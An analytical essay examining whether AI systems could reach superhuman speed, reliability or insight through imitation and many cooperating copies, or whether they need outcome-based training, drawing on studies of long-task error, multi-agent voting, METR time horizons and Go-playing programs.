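Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With $w = 0.1$, a mind 14 times faster finishes the project about six times sooner, and even an infinitely fast one finishes only ten times sooner. If half the project time is spent waiting, greater speed can at most halve the total.

A fast mind could reduce the fraction of time it spends waiting by planning its experiments more carefully, running several at once, or replacing some with simulations. Bostrom suggests that it might also be very small or live in a virtual world, where less happens at human pace. Mathematics and programming involve little waiting, so speed should help there far more than in medicine or construction.

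### Does an imitator's error grow with the length of the task?

Much human intellectual work takes weeks, so a system that loses its way after an hour's worth of work is not a fast version of a person. The standard reason to expect this of imitators is that errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task almost never does. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made an argument of this kind in a 2023 debate, writing on a slide that language models that write one token at a time "are Doomed".

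Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. The longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For even odds of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps can make the feasible task ten times longer. Imitation could deliver such improvements, as larger models trained on more text make fewer slips. The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, whereas a bookkeeper who enters a wrong figure usually finds it when the totals disagree.

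A more serious worry is that one mistake makes the next more likely. Someone who learned to drive only from recordings of an excellent driver would never have seen the car with two wheels on the verge, so they wouldn't know how to get back onto the road. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, because of this problem, an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the task's length. If a learner has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it recovered at once from each mistake, doubling the task's length would only double the number of steps off course.

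One established remedy is to let the learner drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its mistakes. Although the learner's own actions determine which situations the expert sees, this is still imitation, because the learner trains on the expert's corrections and not on how the drive ended.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that even this may be unnecessary. The classical analysis counts the steps at which the imitator chooses wrongly. They analysed an imitator trained instead on the logarithm of the probability it gives to each of the expert's actions, the same score that pretraining uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

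$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is how far the imitator $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert $\pi^*$ in average total reward. On the right, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of strategies the learner chooses among. The learner never sees the reward, which is used only to measure performance. The right side does not include the length of the task. If the reward is one point for finishing the task, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step earns a point, $R$ and the shortfall grow in proportion to the task's length, not its square.

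The proof uses the probability of a whole demonstration, whose logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for its steps. A learner with a good score has therefore learned what complete demonstrations look like. The imitator and the expert are in exactly the same situations until the imitator first departs from what the expert would do, so the chance of a departure is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the imitator's. Once training makes that chance small, how badly the imitator behaves after a departure matters much less.

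This result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's strategy and uses one set of weights for all steps, as language models do. If the learner has a separate strategy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert's choices vary at random and every step earns reward, which is a concern because people rarely do a long job the same way twice. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did not fall further behind their experts as the tasks got longer. The results for generating text were similar but less clear.

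The theory therefore gives no general reason why an imitator must fail at long tasks. However, it guarantees only that the imitator will come close to its demonstrator, and only when the demonstrations are complete. The web has many finished programs but very few step-by-step records of how they were written over months, including the programmers' wrong turns and recoveries. Imitators may struggle with long tasks more because such records are scarce than because imitation is flawed.

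### Measurements of long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can repeat a simple task accurately over many turns. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost every model got the first step right. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But when models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3, fell below a 50% chance of having made no errors within 15 turns.

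The models also became less accurate as they went on, whereas people usually improve with practice. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's answers in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. One would expect this of a system trained to continue text, because a page full of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum. Models with more than 200 billion weights performed well with a long record if it was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

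Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, a skill their developers had strengthened with reinforcement learning, did not have this problem. They stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may direct a model toward succeeding at the task rather than continuing the text. Their simpler explanation is that these models work out each turn afresh, without referring to their old answers. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the problem in models that did not reason at length, which supports this explanation. Deleting turns requires no training, but it is easier to do for a running total than for a project whose history matters.

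A second test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do four. DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning to reason, did more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. The gap between the two DeepSeek models may not be due to outcome-based training alone, because only R1 wrote out its working. Ordinary models could also do longer tasks when asked to show their working, a skill they can learn by imitating people. Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only slightly.

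Newer evidence also suggests that written working is important. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports what models can do across 43 benchmarks when they must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Under this condition, models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. These models had been through outcome-based training, so that training alone does not enable a model to do much longer tasks without room to write out its reasoning.

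METR measures something closer to real work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A long task might be debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The leading models in these measurements have all had outcome-based training,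 so we cannot tell from their horizons how far imitation alone would go.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the earlier data, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. Before 2024, developers relied mainly on pretraining, imitation and human preferences, so horizons can grow without much outcome-based training. The essay predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, which implies that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning has driven the recent pace. But part of the acceleration may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes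 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's data also suggest that random slips are not the main reason models fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each step carried the same small risk of a slip, most tasks of similar length would have mixed results. Many failures must therefore come from something specific that the model cannot do, and reducing random slips would not fix them.

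Success on tidy tasks also overstates reliability in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, time horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data on its internal AI use and 41 times longer than those in Google's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can check the results automatically. If long-task reliability came from outcome-based training, we would expect models to be weak at this work, but the weakness could also arise because people have left fewer clear demonstrations of good judgement to imitate.

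A model can work at superhuman speed without outcome-based training, but it may need that training to be reliable over long tasks, and poor reliability limits how useful the speed is. Suppose a model works a thousand times faster than a person, but someone has to spend six minutes checking it after every hour's worth of human work. Checking then takes up nearly all the time, and the project goes only about ten times faster. If the model needed the same six-minute check only after every ten hours' worth of work, the project would go about 90 times faster on the same hardware.

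## Can many human-level copies make a superhuman whole without outcome-based training?

Running another copy of a model takes more chips but no more training, so a developer with one model as capable as a competent person could soon run ten thousand copies. The copies can all answer the same question and vote, which makes the answer more reliable, or they can divide a task into parts, which gets more done. Neither method needs outcome-based training, but both have limits.

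### Voting and shared errors

Suppose that each member of a group is right with probability $p$ on yes-or-no questions, and that the members make their mistakes independently. If the number of members $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, the majority of a group of independent and reliable voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101. Voting reduces accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

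The theorem fails when members make the same mistakes. Each member's error has a part that is its own and a part that it shares with the others. Averaging many estimates cancels the first part and leaves the second. If the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ members are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to teams of language models. With a correlation of 0.2, ten members are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and ten thousand are worth five. No group of any size can exceed $1/\rho$. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer only about 68% of the time.

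Copies of one model are the hard case because they share all the same knowledge and misconceptions. They differ only in the random choices they make while writing. A vote among them therefore works like lowering the sampling temperature, because it picks the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random from systematic error in Fermi estimates (rough guesses at quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city). Copies of the same model varied almost independently around that model's average answer to a question, so averaging their answers removed the random error. It left the systematic error, which is the error in the average answer and is shared by every copy. If different models had erred independently, averaging about 15 of them would have cut the systematic error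 almost fourfold, but it hardly fell on three of the four sets of questions.

Models from different companies also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions that had since been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen will miss by the same amount. But that is also true of people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The models Spiro tested are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

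A majority vote can miss correct answers that individual models find. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

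Letting copies discuss their answers does not solve the problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small model answer alone, then revise twice after seeing one another's answers. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that did not see each other's answers produced about as much variety as six independent members, and discussion reduced this to 1.8. Accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28%, but it rose just as much when each copy saw only its own earlier answer, so the gain came from revising. Teams that mixed models from three developers kept more variety. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that discussion improves groups of different models but not groups of the same one. Low variety is not always bad, since copies also agree when they are all correct.

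### Pooled forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of these ideas because people have long pooled forecasts and the outcomes eventually become known. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 tournament questions and found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging ten forecasts from a single system clearly beat using one, because each run varies a good deal by chance.

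Pooling is less useful when the members differ greatly in skill. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models predicted how new business ventures would fare. Averaging the predictions of all 20 models, or of only the best three, did worse than using the best model alone.

A group can do better by learning which members to trust. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models and trained two rules for combining them, using 160 questions with known outcomes. He then tested the rules on 94 questions that were settled after every model's training cutoff. Both rules beat every individual model and every simple average. One rule was a neural network, but the other, which gave each model a fixed weight, did about as well. The individual models were substantially less accurate than a prediction market, though they had to answer without searching the internet.

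In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one. They grouped 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons, and in 11 of them found a pair of weaker forecasters that equalled or beat the strongest. Each comparison offered about 70 pairs on average, so this doesn't show that most pairs are good. Combining more than two models did not reliably help.

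In both studies, the members' own weights stayed the same, but their past successes and failures determined how much each one counted. Such a group is free of outcome-based training only in the loose sense. Developers can go much further and train the members to work together. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, consisted of five copies of a network. The network learned both to play and to cooperate from rewards in games against itself, so the team's success is not evidence of how well copies can coordinate without such training.

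### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task into parts makes voting much more useful, because the group can correct each small mistake before it affects the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi with a system called MAKER. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

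MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of the model, which sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Further copies answer the same question until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p$ at 99.9% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about one in a thousand. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times longer takes slightly more than ten times as much computation.

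The system completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Shared errors still caused some trouble, since the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which were often signs of confusion, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

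MAKER relies on agreement alone and never checks whether a move leads to success, so its organisation meets even the strict standard, whatever training GPT-4.1-mini had been through. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into easy moves, and a short computer program could also have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and MAKER shows superhuman reliability only at carrying one out. This could still be valuable in work such as processing tax returns, where people have already worked out the steps and the difficulty is doing millions of them correctly. In early tests, the researchers also had agents decide how to divide a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

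### Teams of agents compared with single agents

Most jobs don't come with a list of steps, so a team must decide who does what and pass information between members. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both. The single agent got more rounds of work so that all the designs used similar amounts of computing.

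| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of the best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

In financial analysis, different agents could look into regulations, company filings and news at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and it used much of its budget on messages. Agents that worked separately did worst, with success 70% below the single agent's. All the teams also did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software.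 In general, adding agents lowered performance when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one record, while team members lose some information when they summarise what they know for each other. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five team designs on questions that require connecting several facts. When the single agent and the whole team could write the same amount of reasoning, the single agent did as well or better, unless it had trouble using all the text in its context.

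These findings support Katja Grace's view that one fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can. Giving a single copy and a group the same total computing power is the right way to test whether organisation adds anything by itself. In practice, however, a company runs more copies to use more computing power than a single copy can use in the time available.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

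The most impressive result from a team of agents so far is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

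OpenAI's staff organised some of this work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that the equations never break down and others for a proof that they can. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also had a coding agent collect each group's most useful ideas to guide the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on his own proof, has questioned how OpenAI solved the problem so fast. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw his work before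 he released it.

The result shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem without their messages overwhelming them. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's fast service, a single copy would have needed about five and a half years to write as much. Running many copies can therefore save a great deal of time, even if much of the writing was repetition or led nowhere. It is also expensive. Willison, a software developer, estimates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

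But the result does not show what many copies could do without outcome-based training. OpenAI doesn't describe how it trained the model, but its earlier reasoning models had learned from rewards for correct answers. The company began the project partly because a new model had performed far better than previous ones, which suggests that it did not expect 10,000 copies of an older model to succeed. It also replaced the model with a further trained version during the work. OpenAI doesn't report giving the problem to 10,000 copies of a model trained only to imitate, which would be needed to isolate the effect of using many copies. Nor does it report giving one copy of its own model the same total budget, which would show whether the team was necessary.

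### Do more people make more discoveries?

Science and business offer a much longer record of what groups can do. Scientific output may not grow in proportion to the number of scientists. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz pointed out that Europe in 1700 had less than a sixth of today's population and only a tiny fraction of today's intellectuals, but it had Newton. Using four lists of important advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean that total output had not grown.

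Goetz blamed organisation. Scientists can read only so many papers, and they tend to read ones that others have already cited. So when a field grows tenfold, it produces ten times as many papers, but the number that are widely read grows much more slowly. On this view, most of the extra discoveries go unnoticed.

Other readers thought that discoveries had become harder. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, but that a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking several perfect sheets and placing wires at exact points between them. The same reader argued that lists of great advances leave out the many smaller discoveries each one built on, and doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Goetz answered that better tools and knowledge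 might offset the growing difficulty. Nobody in the discussion had data that could distinguish between the explanations.

If the trouble is organisation, copies of a model might avoid much of it. Bostrom expected digital minds to be able to share memories, and copies with the same goals would have less reason to compete for credit. If discoveries are getting harder, ten thousand copies would face the same difficulty as ten thousand scientists. The copies would also lack the variety of human scientists, who have read different books and learned from different teachers. The experiments on shared errors suggest this is a serious disadvantage.

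### When a group keeps what works

Human groups also raise a difficulty for the idea of a powerful collective without outcome-based training. Scientists keep the findings that others can replicate, and firms that lose money close. A group that keeps what works is selecting on results, even if none of its members learned that way. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, treats scientific replication, software tests and proof checking as the same operation and calculates how much it helps. If a checker accepts a right answer with probability $\beta$ and a wrong one with probability $\alpha$, then

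$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose that one proposal in a hundred is right, and that a checker accepts 95% of right proposals and 1% of wrong ones. A proposal that passes has about a 49% chance of being right. If it also passes a second, independent checker of the same quality, the chance rises to about 99%. A majority vote among people who are usually wrong could not achieve this. In the Colombian law test, a perfect checker could have raised the group's score from 84.3% to 98.4% without any member learning anything new. Much of a group's effectiveness may therefore come from selecting on results.

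A group that only votes or follows a fixed division of labour is free of outcome-based training in the strict sense if all its members are free of it. A group that tests its finished work and keeps what passes is doing run-time search, so it qualifies only in the loose sense. The Navier–Stokes team would have failed the strict standard even if its members had been trained only to imitate, because OpenAI's staff moved agents and shared ideas according to what had worked.

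The loose sense is harder to apply when a group remembers its results. A software company staffed by ten thousand copies of an imitator might try different ways of working and record in a shared notebook which ones produced good software. Later copies would read the notebook before starting. No model's weights would change, so the company would still count as working without outcome-based training in the loose sense. Yet it would learn from the consequences of its own actions, storing the lessons in the notebook instead of in weights. Unlike weights, the notebook would let people read what the group had learned. They could also return every copy to its original behaviour by removing the notebook, unless developers had meanwhile trained the copies on the methods that worked.

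## Why might superhuman quality of thought require outcome-based training?

A group of imitators with a shared notebook might get steadily better at writing software, because people already know how to do it and the notebook only has to record which of their methods work best. Building an entirely new science is much harder. Steven Byrnes argues that no number of imitators could do it, and that any system able to do it must draw on results.

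Byrnes starts his argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* from the premise that impressive feats need an explanation. If founding a successful company took 100 decisions, each with ten options and only one right choice, an AI that chose at random would succeed once in $10^{100}$ attempts. So if an AI does run innovative companies for years, something must explain how it finds such rare sequences of actions. Byrnes thinks the only workable explanations are imitation and the pursuit of consequences.

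Byrnes then argues that copying cannot go far beyond what people have already done. A human expert also goes only a small step beyond existing knowledge, but people keep taking such steps, each building on the last. Over tens of thousands of years, this took them from the Stone Age to modern industry without any change in their brains. A superintelligent AI would have to be able to do the same, and it would have to rely on consequences to do it, as people did. Byrnes expects developers to keep trying until they build such an AI, because he thinks it would be worth quadrillions of dollars. He expects them to invent a different kind of AI rather than modify language models, but thinks the choice hardly matters because both would rely on consequences.

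Some readers doubted that there are only two explanations. One noted that people learn a lot from surprising observations, which involves neither copying anyone nor pursuing a goal. Another defended the list, arguing that decades of research have found no other method that works. On this view, evolution is a very slow form of learning from results, with at most a few bits of information per lifetime. But models learn from surprise during pretraining, and the data need not come from people. A model could learn to predict weather or chemical reactions, where human performance sets no limit.

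Byrnes's second explanation also covers systems that don't use outcome-based training, such as planning programs that compare the likely effects of different actions but never learn from rewards. Even if a superintelligence must pursue consequences, this doesn't show that its weights must be updated based on results. To show that, Byrnes needs a further argument about how a system adds to its own knowledge.

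### The sealed box

Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world to live in. Nothing enters or leaves for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it is fundamentally impossible for language models as we know them to make progress in that time comparable to what humanity has made since 30,000 BC.

The models would need somewhere to keep what they discover. They could write textbooks and read them when needed, but Byrnes expects them to struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training. They could instead update their weights, but that would require some way to choose which new ideas to learn. He argues that if the models learn whatever seems right, their errors will compound until the whole system breaks down.

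Errors could compound quickly when ideas build on one another. Suppose that each new idea builds on three earlier ones, and that an idea which seems right is sound 95% of the time if all three are sound, and unsound otherwise. If the foundations fail independently, 95% of the first generation of ideas are sound, then 81% of the second, 51% of the third, 13% of the fourth and only one in 500 of the fifth. This assumes that nobody corrects earlier ideas, but people do, often because a bridge falls down or an experiment fails.

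Byrnes therefore thinks that whatever selects the new ideas must be grounded in results. Over the centuries, new lessons would make up a growing share of what the models had learned, until the original human text hardly mattered.

The argument claims both that the models need results to decide what to keep and that they must store what they keep in their weights. If both claims are true, the box contains outcome-based training, because fine-tuning a model on its own ideas that worked rewards results. If only the first is true, the models could keep the ideas that worked in a library, like the company with its notebook, and avoid outcome-based training in the loose sense.

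Mathematics makes the first claim less certain. Mathematicians reject most bad ideas by reading them carefully, and they did so for thousands of years before computers could check a proof. Byrnes uses this history to argue that human progress doesn't depend on an external checker. But it also suggests that judging an argument's steps can sometimes replace waiting for its results. Careful reading resolves far fewer questions in chemistry or medicine.

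According to Byrnes, the human brain constantly rates its own thoughts as promising or unpromising, and over a lifetime these ratings teach a person to have better thoughts. He doesn't think an inventor must first fail millions of times, and he points out that Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded. On this account, results play a less direct role than they do for a model trained with a reward for each correct answer. A person's success on a project may depend mostly on ratings that evolution and earlier experience shaped long before the project's result is known.

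### Can imitation teach a model to keep learning?

Byrnes distinguishes between imitating what a person knows and imitating how that person learns. He was replying to a reader who argued that an imitator that cannot invent is a bad imitator, since people invented writing and a perfect imitation of people could therefore invent it too. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has studied. He expects that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand students would learn category theory and all the common misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a new field.

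*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability. If a user explains something in one conversation, the model normally has no memory of it in the next.

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation cannot supply this ability in practice. A student's brain changes as she learns, but an imitator's weights stay fixed after training. To imitate her over many months, the model would have to work out the effects of all those changes without updating its weights. He compares this to imitating AlphaZero, a game-playing program that starts with random moves and improves through millions of weight updates. Someone could train a network on records of AlphaZero's progress, but the only practical way to find out how AlphaZero will play after another million updates is to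 carry them out. The ability would then come from AlphaZero's learning method, not from imitation.

Byrnes uses linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, to illustrate the problem. Suppose that developers remove everything related to the subject from a language model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context, the text it can see while answering. Byrnes confidently predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the textbooks don't cover, or develop the subject further. The subject consists of many ideas that depend on each other. For example, a sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is.

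A person can learn the subject from the same books in a few months because earlier chapters change how she reads later ones. The model has to interpret the whole collection again for each token it writes, by passing information through a fixed sequence of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Byrnes thinks this is too few steps to get from no knowledge of matrices to an understanding of eigenvectors.

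Several readers replied that a model can escape this limit by writing out its reasoning. When it writes a token, the result of the last layer becomes an input to the first layer on the next pass. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $T$ tokens, the longest possible chain of steps grows from

$$L \quad\text{to about}\quad T \times L.$$

A model with 100 layers can do a million sequential steps of computation over 10,000 tokens, instead of 100 for a single token. It could first write an explanation of matrices, then use it to understand matrix multiplication, and so on. It could also write notes for later use, such as where to look for a certain kind of bug. One reader argued that the intermediate results a model stores as it reads can do the same job as updated weights, since both affect how it processes the next token.

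Byrnes answers that notes are only more text, and that a model that can't understand the good explanations already in textbooks won't understand explanations it wrote itself. He compares this to a long line of capable adults who have never seen linear algebra, each working for one hour before passing notes to the next. He thinks they would never invent the subject, however good the notes were, because nobody would have enough time to absorb the ideas and build on them.

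The disagreement is therefore about how well a model can use its notes, which researchers could measure. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but people have run smaller, similar ones. Levine and colleagues' model, trained on pre-1931 text, could only write one-line Python programs and make small changes to its examples, which fits Byrnes's prediction. However, the model was small and had seen only a few example programs, not a textbook.

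Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tested larger models on two obscure programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, and a Befunge program is a path across a grid. The researchers gave each model the complete rules and some explained examples, then asked for programs that would be easy to write in Python. They compared several ordinary models, including GPT-4o, with o1, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

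| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print a two-letter word, after one example | 2% | 71% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word, after one example | 72% | 70% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows suggest that a model can learn to use rules that appear only in its context, and that written reasoning helps a lot. Han and colleagues think the reinforcement learning behind o1 probably contributed to its success. But o1 had no advantage in Befunge, and it failed at sorting even after ten examples. Its advantage elsewhere may also come partly from having room to reason, as with the two DeepSeek models. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

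Other readers accepted that the weights must change but doubted that results must drive the changes. One mentioned a method from Sakana AI, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces an update to a language model's weights. Another thought that occasionally training a model on its own reasoning might be enough. Byrnes doesn't count the Sakana method as real continual learning. He objects to training a model on its own ideas for the same reason as in the sealed box example, that something still has to tell the good ideas from the bad.

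### Evidence from games

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because every game has a result and researchers can train similar programs with and without using it. DeepMind did this in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. The program started with random moves and played millions of games against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

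$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. The second term compares the probability $p(a)$ that the network gave each move with the probability $\pi(a)$ that the search gave it, and the last term keeps the weights small. The second term is the usual formula for imitation, except that the demonstrator is the program's own search. The search improves along with the network because it relies on estimates that the game results have corrected.

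DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained program was beating it within a day. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

This is direct evidence that predicting experts' moves and playing well are different skills, and that a system can improve at the first while remaining far weaker at the second. It doesn't show that learning from results is enough on its own, because even AlphaGo Zero's network, trained on the results of millions of games, needed search to surpass the best human players. DeepMind rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network played its preferred move without search. The version of AlphaGo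 that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

IBM's Deep Blue had already reached superhuman skill at chess through search, without outcome-based training in the loose sense. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Its programmers set most of its rules for judging a position by hand, with help from grandmasters. The program looked ahead to the results of its possible moves, but it was not trained on results in any important way.

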